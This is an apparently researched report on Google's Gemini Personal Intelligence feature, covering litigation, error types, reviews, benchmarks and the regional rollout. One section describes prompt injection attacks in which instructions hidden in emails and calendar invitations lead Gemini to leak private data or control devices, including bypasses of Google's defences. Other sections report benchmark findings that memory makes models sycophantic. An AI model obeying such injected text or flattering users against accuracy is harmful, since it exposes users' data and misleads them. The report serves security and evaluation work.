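In 2025, two Google users sued the company in California over a different setting. They alleged that Google first let people choose whether to use Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, then turned it on by default. One of them, Thomas Thele, claimed that Google did not notify users of the change or get their consent, the National Law Review reported. The proposed class could include anyone in the US whose messages Gemini tracked after Google turned on these "Smart features".

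Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. Google had argued that the plaintiffs could not identify any message that Gemini had accessed or misused, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). Wise agreed that they had not shown any effect on their own data. US federal courts require plaintiffs to show concrete harm, and the litigator Wen explains that describing what an AI tool could do was not enough. The plaintiffs also could not get an order against future tracking, because they could remove the risk by turning the setting off.

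The ruling did not decide whether Google's conduct was lawful, and Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to revise their claims. On 18 August, MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported that they had filed an amended complaint, which accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats while presenting the feature as opt-in.

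Personal Intelligence, by contrast, is off by default. The two are still related, because a user must turn on a neighbouring setting, "Smart features in other Google products", to connect Workspace to Gemini.

Users who sued over Personal Intelligence would probably face a different obstacle, their own consent. Wise noted that the plaintiffs had not seen Gemini use their data, for example in personalized suggestions. Users of Personal Intelligence routinely see such suggestions, so they could more easily show that Gemini had used their data, but Google would point out that they had agreed to it. People who emailed those users had not agreed, but they would find it hard to prove that Gemini had read their emails.

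### Hidden instructions in emails and invitations

Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them an email or a calendar invitation, and Gemini may later read it to answer a question. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from the user. Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness, for example by hiding instructions in an email. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* compares the threat to phishing.

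Venkatachary lists encryption among the feature's safeguards, but encryption does not stop this kind of attack, because Gemini has to read the decrypted text.

In August 2025, Israeli researchers published *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study of Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. According to The Decoder, they found that instructions hidden in ordinary items could make Gemini leak sensitive data or control physical devices. The researchers argued that people often underestimate the risk. Schneier (2025) called the study "really good research" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*.

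Google added defences after the security company SafeBreach demonstrated an attack through calendar invitations that same month. In January 2026, another security company, Miggo, disclosed that it had bypassed those defences, also with a calendar invitation. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reports that the attack could extract private meeting data with little action by the victim. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) reports that Google added further protections after Miggo told it about the problem.

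Google uses several layers of defence. It trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks and built five more protections around them, which it listed in June 2025 in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the text
- reminders to the model to stick to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links
- requests for the user's confirmation
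- notices that tell users when Google has blocked an attack

Miggo's result suggests that such layers reduce the risk without removing it. In April 2026, Google likewise described prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

The August 2025 study predates Personal Intelligence, so it does not show how well the feature resists attack. But Personal Intelligence probably increases users' exposure to attack. A single question can lead Gemini to read emails, calendar entries and files together, which gives attackers more places to hide instructions and more data to reach. Requiring confirmation can stop Gemini from sending a message or making a purchase the user did not want, which matters more now that Google lets Gemini carry out tasks. Confirmation offers less protection against false answers, because Gemini does not need the user's permission to answer.

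## January to March 2026: the American test

Gemini can also give false answers when nobody is attacking it. When Google began testing Personal Intelligence in the United States on 14 January 2026, it published a list of eight kinds of error that users might see. Reviewers who tried the feature on their own mail and photos found some of these errors and others that Google had not listed.

The first testers were AI Pro and Ultra subscribers using the Gemini app. Personal Intelligence came to AI Mode on 22 January under Labs, Google's label for experiments. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, eligible subscribers got access automatically but had to connect Gmail and Google Photos in the Search settings. Someone who had already connected both to the Gemini app presumably had to connect them again in Search.

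These testers were not typical. They paid at least $20 a month for AI, so they probably used it more than the free users who came later, and may have been quicker to spot its mistakes.

### The errors Google listed in advance

Venkatachary's technical paper describes the eight errors with examples but does not sort them by cause. The system's design suggests two main causes. The engine may fail to return something the answer needs (a retrieval error), or the model may draw the wrong conclusion from the right material (an inference error). The last column gives the likelier cause of each of the eight.

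| Error | Google's example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalization | A coffee lover asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops | Inference |
| Another person's tastes | A user buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday, and Gemini suggests more such concerts | Inference |
| Missing records | A summary of last month's activities includes only a fraction of them | Mostly retrieval |
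| Confused dates | Gemini treats an upcoming application deadline as past | Inference |
| Misread relationships | Gemini takes a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend | Inference |
| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Either |
| Purchases assumed to be final | Gemini recommends the next book in a series after the user returned the first | Either |
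| Forgotten corrections | Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Either |

Google calls the first error "tunnel vision". In another of its examples, a user asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. This is harder to fix than the coffee shop example because many people training for a marathon do want running socks, so Gemini has to infer which kind the user wants or ask.

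More data can make an inference error worse. Woodward gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini may infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent only goes there because of a son. The engine has found the right photos, but each extra one seems to support the wrong inference. A YouTube account shared by a household causes similar errors.

The mistake with the returned book could be a retrieval error or an inference error. The purchase and return produce two emails, a receipt and a refund notice. The engine might retrieve only the receipt, or the model might receive both emails and still recommend the sequel. Context packing could also drop the refund when it condenses the emails. Each fault would need a different fix.

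Some errors come from missing or outdated data. A couple may separate without ever mentioning it in an email, while years of anniversary bookings stay in the mailbox. Changes may also take days to show up in Gemini's answers, so a dinner the user has moved could still appear under its old date.

Google's main remedy is for the user to correct Gemini in the chat, for instance by saying "I don't like golf". But the last error Venkatachary lists is that Gemini sometimes misses a correction, often when the prompt is ambiguous. Google's example is ambiguous too, because someone who doesn't usually eat steak might still want it on a birthday.

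Missing records are probably the hardest errors for a user to notice. A suggestion to book dinner with an ex-husband is obviously wrong, but a summary of last month that leaves out half the events may look complete.

### What reviewers found

Google's executives supplied the first success stories. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Google offers users option to plug AI mode into their photos, email* identifies Robby Stein, a vice-president in Google Search, as the writer of the AI Mode announcement. When Stein was looking for sneakers, AI Mode suggested a new style from a brand Stein had just bought from, and Stein ordered them at once. In the same post, Stein warned that AI Mode might connect unrelated topics or misunderstand the context.

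Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the feature a harder task, asking for sightseeing ideas for parents who had already visited the San Francisco Bay Area a few times. Gemini inferred that they had already done the hikes and the redwood forests, so it suggested museums and gardens. Briefly's *With Personal Intelligence, Google finally admits how much it knows about you* quotes Dixit as saying that Gemini explained it had followed "breadcrumbs" across the Google account. The clues were photos taken at Muir Woods, messages between relatives, a parking reservation, and an earlier search for gentle hikes for older people.

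None of those items contains the answer, so Gemini did reason across sources, though it may also have been lucky. The same clues could mean that the parents love easy walks and would enjoy another, but Dixit knew the parents and judged Gemini's inference correct. Gemini's explanation may also be inaccurate, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match how it produced the answer. Dixit could check that the parking reservation existed but not whether it had affected the suggestion.

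Gemini also handled simpler lookups well. Landymore reports in *The Amount Google's AI Knows About You* that it found Dixit's licence plate number in photos and used emails to work out when the car insurance was due for renewal. Dixit called the feature "scary-good".

Allison Johnson's *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar* (2026), a review for the technology site The Verge from the week after the launch, was more mixed. Johnson asked for book recommendations and found them "annoyingly spot-on". In a conversation about a failing lawn, Gemini listed native plants, added reminders to Johnson's calendar and made a shopping list for the hardware store. A couple of months earlier, it had routinely failed to add things to the calendar when asked.

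Gemini began making mistakes when Johnson needed exact details about places. Johnson asked for unfamiliar Seattle neighbourhoods to photograph, with a stop for coffee. Gemini inferred from personal data that Johnson used to live in Ballard and left it off the list. The neighbourhoods it chose were good, but it placed a restaurant in the wrong one, sent Johnson to a café that did not exist at the address, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps listed as closed. It also planned a bike ride, but its link to the route opened different directions in Google Maps.

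Johnson concluded that Gemini now handled the personal part reliably but that checking the rest "started to feel like more work than it was worth". The remaining mistakes concern public facts and are not among Google's eight errors. Personal Intelligence may make them more common, because a tailored list includes less famous places, and a language model probably has worse information about those.

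An American investor who writes the blog Tremendous had the opposite experience with a personal fact. In *I Tested Google's New Personal Intelligence* (2 April 2026), the investor asked Gemini for the flight number of an upcoming trip to Tokyo. Gemini answered that the flight was with Japan Airlines to Narita, but it was with United to Haneda. The engine may have missed the booking and the model may then have guessed a likely answer, which is worse than reporting that it found nothing.

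Two other requests went better. Gemini found a photo from a visit to Kentucky, and in about 30 seconds it listed the company founders with whom the investor had exchanged the most emails a year earlier. The investor estimated that this would have taken at least half an hour by hand, and gave the list the top grade. But the investor had forgotten most of the people on it, and so would have had more trouble noticing a missing name than checking the flight.

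The harshest criticism was of over-personalization. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, Amanda Caswell writes that when asked for a chicken recipe, Gemini replied with something like a reminder that Caswell would be promoting a book at a book fair in September and would therefore want to save time on cooking. Caswell says this happened "nearly every time". The site had been much more enthusiastic in March, when its article *Google's 'Personal Intelligence' connects your emails, photos and purchases* called the feature a big step toward AI that understands a person's life.

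Unlike the other reviewers, Caswell could compare the answers with those from a work account without Personal Intelligence. The work account's answers stuck to the question, and the personal account's answers improved once Caswell turned the feature off. The comparison is rough because two accounts can differ in their settings and past chats. Caswell also blamed Gemini's use of earlier conversations, so the connected apps may have contributed little to the problem. Still, the recipe closely resembles Google's coffee shop example.

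Even accurate answers made some reviewers uneasy. Gemini mentioned Johnson's husband and child by name. Johnson had known in theory that it could, but found it different when it did. Landymore worries that a chatbot that knows so much about its user may seem like a trustworthy companion, at a time when some people have developed delusions after long conversations with AI.

The reviews show that the feature can make surprisingly good inferences and also fail at simple lookups, but not how often it does either. Each reviewer tried a handful of requests, and none repeated the same request many times or counted the errors.

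### Measuring over-personalization

Researchers have measured similar faults in language models with a memory, which stores facts about the user from earlier conversations. None of the studies below tested Personal Intelligence, although several included Gemini models.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions for 20 users with long conversation histories. The researchers tested six models, both without memory and with each of four memory systems, for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal facts, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy). Another language model graded the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy. The repetition score was 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers, so more varied answers scored higher.

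The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Simple search" retrieves the stored text closest to the question. MemU, a more elaborate system, also summarizes what it stores.

| Test | No memory | Simple search | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions unrelated to the user's interests | 99.6 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
| Questions that only seem related to the user | 95.2 | 40.2 | 22.4 |
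| Variety of answers | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.3 |
| Resisting false statements | 88.6 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| Resisting one-sided moral views | 87.8 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
| Rejecting memories that never existed | 26.4 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| Overall | 70.6 | 52.1 | 33.1 |

Simple search lowered Gemini's overall score by 26 percent, and MemU lowered it by 53 percent. Across all the models, memory lowered scores by 26 to 61 percent. A model without memory has no personal facts to misuse, so some drop on the first two tests was likely. The size of the drop is still striking, because a model could ignore facts that don't matter.

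Hu and colleagues found two reasons why models fail to do that. The memory systems returned personal facts even for completely unrelated questions, when they should have returned nothing. The models then gave those facts too much attention, which is the numerical weight a model assigns to each token it has read. On average, a token from memory got more than twice the weight of a token from the question.

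Better retrieval would not necessarily help. When a question only seemed related to the retrieved facts, the two were often very similar in meaning, with an average similarity of around 80 percent for MemU. The marathon and the socks are probably an example. A search by meaning would rank the marathon highly for a question about socks, and only a judgement about what the user wants could keep it out of the answer.

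Improving a system's memory may make over-personalization worse. With the model GPT-4o mini, the most capable memory system, MEMOS, scored 78 on a separate test of recalling facts from past conversations, against 49 for simple search. On OP-Bench it scored 42, against 56 for simple search. A third system, Mem0, was an exception to this pattern, because it over-personalized despite very poor recall. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the retrieved facts, but this only partly reduced over-personalization and often made useful personalization worse.

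In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for a similar problem they call cross-domain leakage, in which a fact from one part of a person's life affects an answer about another part where it is irrelevant. They gave each model 4 to 16 facts about an invented user, followed by a question. Another model then graded the answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of the facts, and a grade of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rate was 53 percent. The worst leaks occurred when facts about education and formative experiences affected answers about health.

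That figure comes from a search for cases that make models fail, so it does not mean that half of ordinary answers go wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the first combinations of facts and questions. A search algorithm then kept varying the ones that caused the most trouble, and people checked that the final cases were realistic. The benchmark is useful for comparing models under pressure but is a poor guide to how often someone like Caswell would get a strange recipe.

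It also included 100 questions where the model should use what it knows about the user, so a model could not do well overall by always ignoring that information. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate for leakage, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these questions. The two skills were only weakly related, so a company that wants both has to test each one.

Personal Intelligence differs from these set-ups in ways that could help or hurt. It searches for facts when it needs them instead of starting every chat with a fixed list, and Gemini first checks whether a question is personal. But it searches a far larger store, which holds more facts that seem relevant but aren't. Personal Intelligence also started with Gemini 3 models, which are newer than the Gemini 2.5 Flash that Hu and colleagues tested.

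Whether an answer is over-personalized depends partly on the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two answers to their own questions, both written by the same model, but only one using memories about them. Users did not always find an answer better for including relevant personal facts, which supports Caswell's point that an assistant can remember correctly and still be annoying.

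The experiment also raises a doubt about OP-Bench and PersistBench, which both use language models as graders. In the experiment, a language model's predictions of which answer people would prefer were little more accurate than always picking the more popular type. Grading for the benchmarks is easier because it means applying a written definition of failure instead of predicting someone's taste, but a user might not mind everything the graders mark as a fault.

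As a remedy, the study proposes a reward model, a program that developers can use in training to predict how much a person will like an answer. An ordinary reward model scores an answer y to a question q as R(q, y). The new one also takes the user's memories M as input and gives R(q, y, M), so it can learn when a personal fact is welcome. Google could probably train something similar from the thumbs-down ratings it asked users to give.

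### Personal facts in the wrong setting

A personal fact can do more damage in a message to someone else than in an over-personalized recipe, which only annoys the user. Suppose a tenant asks Gemini to write to the landlord about a late rent payment, and Gemini finds a hospital bill that explains the delay. The bill is relevant, but the tenant may not want the landlord to know about it.

A 2025 benchmark called CIMemories tests this. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it gives a model an invented person's profile, with more than 100 facts about matters such as health, money and relationships, and a task to complete, such as applying for a bank loan. For every fact and task, the benchmark specifies whether sharing the fact would be appropriate. Medical history, for example, does not belong in a loan application.

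*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) names CIMemories and PersistBench as the only two benchmarks known to test directly for such leaks. CIMemories gives the model a profile full of sensitive facts all at once, whereas Gemini would first have to retrieve the hospital bill. But a real mailbox contains many more such facts, and nobody has labelled which are suitable to share with a landlord.

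Google's list of eight errors does not include this problem. Every example concerns an answer that the user reads, and Google's promise to avoid proactive assumptions about health does not clearly cover a letter the user has asked for. The simplest protection is to read the draft before sending it. That works for a short email, though people may skim a long one.

*Privacy Collapse* also reports that further training for harmless purposes can weaken a model's ability to tell appropriate from inappropriate sharing. If this applies to Gemini, Google would need to repeat such tests with each new version.

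### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder for users to notice because an answer that agrees with them rarely feels wrong. None of the reviewers tested for it, and Google's list does not include it.

Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They measured whether models became too ready to agree and started to reflect the user's point of view. Memory profiles, which summarize what a model has learned about a person, caused the largest increases in agreement, including a 45 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these results, this is the closest to Google's product because it involves a Gemini model and data from real users. But the profiles came from chats, while Personal Intelligence can also use email, photos and searches.

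Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was invented and had nothing to do with the user, so long context of any kind may cause part of the effect. Models shifted toward the user's point of view only when they could accurately infer it. A mailbox could make that easier, because newsletters and donation receipts often reveal a person's politics. Gemini might then slant its answer to a question about taxes without mentioning those emails.

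PersistBench found a median failure rate of 97 percent for sycophancy, much higher than for leakage. Its questions were objective and did not prompt the model to agree, but the stored facts included the user's beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues again chose cases that make models fail, so Jain and Park's smaller effect is probably a better guide to everyday use. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined three popular memory systems, including Mem0, over several conversations and also found that they may increase sycophancy.

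Agreeing with the user does little harm in some of the tasks that Google advertises. For example, a shopper who likes a brand may be happy to see more of it. Agreement is riskier when someone asks whether to take a medicine or who was right in a quarrel, and Gemini has years of messages from only one side.

### What Google reported in March

The test with paid plans ended on 17 March, when Google began opening the feature to free users in the US, according to MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users* (2026). Google's monthly summary of new features, *Gemini Drop updates March 2026* (2026), then described it as free for all Gemini users in the US.

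Two months earlier, Google had said that it was starting small in order to learn. In its March announcement, it described what it had learned in one sentence, saying that people were "appreciating the highly tailored help" and "asking new types of questions". Google then suggested further uses, such as finding a bag to match new shoes, fixing a device after Gemini looks up the exact model in a purchase receipt, or choosing a place to eat during a layover based on the walk between gates. For the layover suggestion, Gemini must get several personal and public facts right at once, which it failed to do in Johnson's test.

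The January announcements for the Gemini app and AI Mode warned about mistakes, but the March one did not, even though it addressed a much larger group with less experience of the feature. Google also did not say how many subscribers had taken part, how many of them had turned the feature off, or whether any of the eight errors had become less common. It had replaced Gemini 3 Pro with 3.1 Pro in the middle of the test but published no comparison of the two on personal questions.

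Google must have had some data from subscribers' thumbs-down ratings, but these would miss many of the errors that users cannot see, such as an event missing from a summary or an answer that agrees too readily with the user. To count those errors, Google would need testers who already know the right answers, such as people who kept a full diary of the month that Gemini summarizes.

On 26 March, nine days after the free launch, Google announced in its release notes that people could import their preferences and entire chat history into Gemini from other companies' AI apps. This gave Gemini another source of personal information.

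## 14 April 2026: who received the feature

On 14 April 2026, four weeks after it began offering Personal Intelligence free in the United States, Google opened the feature to subscribers in most other countries. It made one global announcement and issued separate texts for several markets, but listed only the places it excluded.

### Who qualified

The expansion covered AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers aged 18 or over with personal Google accounts. Business, enterprise and education accounts remained excluded. A teacher with a school account could still use Personal Intelligence by subscribing through a personal account, but Gemini would then search the teacher's personal mailbox, not the school one.

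In May, Google's product page listed the web, Android and iOS as supported platforms. The list did not include the new Mac app.

The biggest change in April was that the feature went from English only to every language the Gemini app supports. In March, Google's setup instructions still required Americans to set Gemini to English. The American reviews are therefore a poor guide to how well the feature works in Arabic or Malay, and Google gave no results for individual languages.

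Some eligible subscribers may have received only part of the feature. Google warned in the March instructions that the connection to Google Photos was not available in all regions. Subscribers without it could still ask about emails, but Gemini could not read a number plate from a picture for them, which it had done for Woodward.

The list of exceptions also changed within weeks. A footnote in Google's monthly summary of new features, *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in April's Gemini Drop*, excluded South Korea, Australia and Nigeria as well as the European countries. By May, the product page's list included Nigeria but not South Korea or Australia.

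### Which apps Gemini could read

Google's announcements named four sources: Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Some press reports had longer lists. *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence is now rolling out globally* (Richards, 2026) included Maps, Drive and Calendar, and *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence Global Rollout* (Blockchain.News, 2026) mentioned Docs.

The longer lists are consistent with Google's, which included only the best-known apps. The Workspace switch also covers Drive, Calendar and Docs. According to the March instructions, the "Search services" switch covers saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, so someone who connected Search to get better book recommendations also let Gemini use their saved Maps data. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, came closest to what users see in the settings, listing Workspace, Photos, YouTube and Search.

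### Three dates for one launch

Different sources put the launch on 14, 15 or 24 April. The global announcement was on the 14th. Android Authority and Arab News covered the launch that day, as did iPhone in Canada's *Google Gemini Can Now See Your Gmail and Photos in Canada* (2026), which had an email from Google.

The date of 15 April comes mainly from later reports, and time zones may explain some of them. Manila and Kuala Lumpur are 15 hours ahead of California in April, so 10 a.m. at Google's headquarters is 1 a.m. the next day there. Google's texts for both countries also described a rollout "over the course of the day", so some subscribers may have had to wait until the 15th. In the Arab world, the confusion came from Al Bawaba's *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in the Arab World* (2026), which reproduced Google's press release on 16 April and kept the word "today".

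Google published its April summary on the 24th. The Gemini app's account on X also posted about the global rollout that day, and Blockchain.News covered the post as a new development. Google was probably repeating its earlier news, since the summary also included the Mac app, which was nine days old by then. But the post referred to subscribers "in more countries", so Google may have added countries that day.

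The August version of Google's English release notes doesn't mention the expansion, so it doesn't help settle the date. Its entries go from 26 March to the Mac app on 15 April and then to 19 May. Google had recorded the American launch in the release notes in January.

### The Arab world and Syria

Google's *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* offered the feature to "all users in the Arab World" with one of the three plans. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported from a separate Google statement that every Arab country except Syria would get it. Najeeb Jarrar, Google's marketing director for the Middle East and Africa, promised Arabic speakers a "much more personalised and helpful experience".

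Syria's exclusion probably had little to do with Personal Intelligence, because Gemini itself seems to have been unavailable there. *Request to enable Google Gemini for everyday users in Syria*, a post on Google's developer forum, asked the company to give ordinary Syrians access. Syria is missing from the September 2025 version of Google's list of countries where developers can use Gemini, and from the list of countries for Gemini in Chrome that The Tech Outlook published in June 2026. Neither list covers the Gemini app, but together with the forum request they make it unlikely that Syrians could subscribe.

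Google gave The National no reason for excluding Syria. War alone would not explain it, because both lists include Sudan and Yemen. American sanctions are a more likely cause, since for many years they restricted what US technology companies could supply to Syria. But the US lifted most of those sanctions in 2025, and Syria was still missing from the Chrome list the following June. Google may have been slow to change its policy, or the remaining export rules may have kept it from adding Syria.

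### The same text with a local example

Google reused much of Woodward's January announcement for Malaysia and the Philippines. Both texts mention a parent with hundreds of golf course photos and suggest correcting Gemini with "Remember, I prefer window seats". They differ mainly in the example they use.

In the Malaysian version, Google replaced the minivan example with a school-holiday trip to Penang. The user asks, "what are my travel plans for Penang?" Gemini makes a timeline from the booking emails and finds a screenshot of a map to a café. It also suggests where to eat nasi kandar, a local dish of rice and curries, based on a YouTube video the user watched.

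Google adapted the privacy explanation to match. Woodward had written that Google doesn't train its systems to learn a user's number plate, and in the Malaysian text Google makes the same promise about "your booking details". Google probably used the same script in India, because Deccan Herald described an almost identical trip to Coastal Karnataka, with a gift idea in place of the Malaysian souvenir.

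Woodward described something that had happened, whereas the Malaysian text describes a trip for readers to "imagine", so it is no evidence that Gemini can do all this reliably. Less than two weeks earlier, the American investor who writes Tremendous had reported that Gemini got both the airline and the airport wrong for an upcoming flight. The Penang timeline depends on details of this kind.

Mindanao Times' *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in the Philippines* reproduces the release, in which a user asks Gemini for a three-day Tokyo itinerary based on what they enjoyed on a 2023 visit. This request is harder to meet because old bookings and photos show where the user went, but not necessarily what they liked. For example, someone may have taken thirty pictures of a temple they found too crowded to visit again.

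The Philippine release also has a passage about Gemini 3 that is not in Woodward's post. Google calls the model "a leap in how the AI understands nuance", saying it can tell a generic request from one that requires knowing the user's history. Gemini mentioned a book fair when Caswell asked for a chicken recipe, so this does not work as well as the release suggests.

Google also claimed that this ability makes Gemini 3 "significantly more capable than standard chatbots", but gave no test results and did not name the chatbots. Local coverage repeated the passage without questioning it. Philstar Tech's *Google enables app-syncing for Gemini to create ‘tailored’ responses* (2026) called Gemini 3 the company's latest model, although 3.1 Pro had replaced 3 Pro in February. Daily Tribune's *Gemini gets personal*, a shorter report, mentioned only a move toward "more context-aware assistance".

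The three regional texts also differ in how much they tell users about the risks:

| Topic | Malaysia | Philippines | Arab world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Trip to Penang | Weekend in Tokyo | Brief mention of books and itineraries |
| Training on prompts and responses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filtering personal data before training | Yes | No | No |
| Caution about sensitive topics such as health | Yes | Yes | No |
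| Warning about mistakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What happens to older app connections | No | Yes | No |

The Arab text is much shorter, which may be why it leaves so much out. But Google kept the reassuring parts, such as the user's control over the apps and the point that the data is already on its servers. Someone who read only that post would not learn that Google can train on their chats, or that Gemini might mistake a parent at a golf course for a golfer.

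### Canada and Japan

Google used its American tyre example again in Canada. MobileSyrup described a driver asking what tyres to get and Gemini identifying the car from a photo taken months earlier. iPhone in Canada added that the advice might draw on the user's recent driving habits.

WiFi HiFi's *Personal Intelligence for Gemini Launches in Canada* mentioned that Gemini also refers to past chats unless the user turns off a separate setting, a default that the Malaysian, Philippine and Arab texts left out. A Canadian who turned on Personal Intelligence only to search Gmail could therefore get answers influenced by old conversations, which Caswell blamed for some of the over-personalization.

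Japan was not among the exceptions, so its subscribers qualified on the global terms and could use the feature in Japanese.

### Whether India's cheapest plan was included

Two Indian reports differ from Google's global terms. Business Today wrote that the feature would go first to AI Pro and Ultra users in India, and Samaddar, of the technology site Beebom, also named only those two plans. Neither mentioned AI Plus, although Google had sold it in India since 10 December 2025 (Kansal, 2025, *Do more with AI for less*).

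This matters more in India than in the US because the price gap between the plans is wider. In May, Smartprix listed AI Plus at 399 rupees a month and AI Pro at 1,950, nearly five times as much. In the US, Pro cost two and a half times as much as Plus at the time. If the reports were right, many Indian subscribers would have had to pay far more to get the feature.

AI Plus subscribers in India were probably included. Google's global announcement covered all three plans, and its April summary offered the feature to "international Google AI plan subscribers" with no exception for India. The Indian reports may have followed a local text that kept the wording from January, when the feature was only for Pro and Ultra. Or Google may have started with those two plans in India and added AI Plus within days. In either case, AI Plus subscribers in India were eligible by 24 April under Google's published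 terms.

### Subscribers who paid Google nothing

The April expansion required a subscription, but Google had given many subscriptions away for free. Press reports still often described it as a launch for paying users.

The largest giveaway may have been in India. On 30 October 2025, Google announced a partnership with Reliance, the company behind the mobile network Jio. Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025), in *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, set out the terms:

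- Customers with an unlimited 5G plan from Jio get Google AI Pro for 18 months at no extra cost.
- The offer starts with customers aged 18 to 25 and will "soon" extend to every eligible Jio customer in the country.
- Customers activate it in Jio's own app.

Google valued the offer at about 35,100 rupees, which equals 18 months of AI Pro at the monthly price of 1,950 rupees that Smartprix listed. Even the first customers to sign up would keep the plan until the end of April 2027, so everyone who had taken the offer still had it when Personal Intelligence arrived.

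Google said only that "millions" of people would get access. It did not say how many customers had an eligible phone plan, and the number who activated the offer would be smaller. Those who activated it would have met the main conditions for Personal Intelligence in April, as long as they used a personal account. Both the offer and Personal Intelligence required users to be at least 18.

Jio customers could therefore use the feature without paying Google, while customers of other networks needed a subscription or had to wait for the free release. If Business Today and Samaddar were right about AI Plus, Jio customers also got access before people who paid Google 399 rupees a month for that plan.

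Students in several countries also had free access to AI Pro. In May 2025, Google offered students over 18 in Japan, Indonesia, Brazil and the UK a free upgrade through July 2026. That August, it offered a free year to students in the US, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil who signed up by 6 October. Both offers still covered those students in April 2026. A student in Tokyo or Jakarta could therefore qualify for Personal Intelligence without paying, but one in London with the same free plan could not. The National reported that Google gave free Gemini subscriptions to university students in the United Arab Emirates in October 2025.

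Canadians had more reason to see the feature as something they were paying for. AI Plus cost C$10.99 a month there, with half off for the first two months, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google AI Plus Officially Launches in Canada with New 50% Off Promo* (2026). Anyone who subscribed on the first day, 27 January, had just started paying full price when Personal Intelligence arrived.

These offers make it hard to judge demand from the number of subscribers who use the feature. A Jio customer may have activated AI Pro mainly for its two terabytes of storage, unlike a Canadian who has chosen to pay for Google's AI every month. Google has continued to give plans away since the expansion. In August 2026, IANS's *Google launches one-year free AI Plus plan for Indian college students* (2026) reported another free offer, for the cheapest plan.

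## Why Europe, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were left out

Google has not said why it left the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of Personal Intelligence, or when they might get it. Its product page lists the excluded places without a reason or a date. In April, Thurrott reported that the exclusion applied "for now".

The most likely explanation is that European data protection law and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) would probably require Google to change how it asks for consent, and that Google often treats Europe, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as one group when it launches products that use personal data. This is an inference from the laws and from other launches. Google has neither confirmed nor denied it.

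### The full list of exclusions

The European exclusion covers 32 countries, 30 of them in the EEA. The list of other excluded countries changed during the spring. On 15 April, *Gemini’s smartest feature expands globally, but not everywhere* (2026) listed Nigeria and South Korea as excluded, and Google's April summary also named Australia. Of these three, only Nigeria was still on the list in May, so South Korea and Australia seem to have been excluded for a few weeks at most.

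Google followed a similar pattern with Gemini Spark, its agent for carrying out tasks. *What's new for Gemini Spark* (Google, 2026) records an expansion on 17 June that left out Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria and the three European areas. On 14 July, Google removed the first six from the list of exclusions but kept Nigeria and the European areas. Google apparently needed only a little more time for the six, but had a more lasting problem with the other four.

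European law cannot explain every exclusion, since Nigeria was also left out. Nigeria has had a data protection act since 2023, and in 2024 its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million, partly over its use of WhatsApp users' data. The law and the fine could have made Google cautious, but Google has not said so.

### How the Digital Markets Act restricts combining data

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts special duties on gatekeepers, very large companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The European Commission decides which companies are gatekeepers and which of their services the duties cover. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not do either of the following without the user's consent:

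- combine personal data from a designated service with personal data from any of its other services
- use personal data from a designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the other way round

The article also restricts some uses of data for advertising, and it restricts signing people in to other services to combine their data. In its report *Combining data and bundling services under the Digital Markets Act* (2024), the German consumer federation vzbv describes the rule as a "fundamental ban" with an exception for consent.

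The European Commission lists eight designated Google services: Search, YouTube, Maps, Shopping, Play, Chrome, Android and Google's advertising service. Gmail is not among them. Macfarlanes' *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act* and Digital Watch's *European Commission designates six tech companies as gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* report that Gmail met the thresholds, which are usually 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Google persuaded the Commission that Gmail was nevertheless not an important gateway for businesses.

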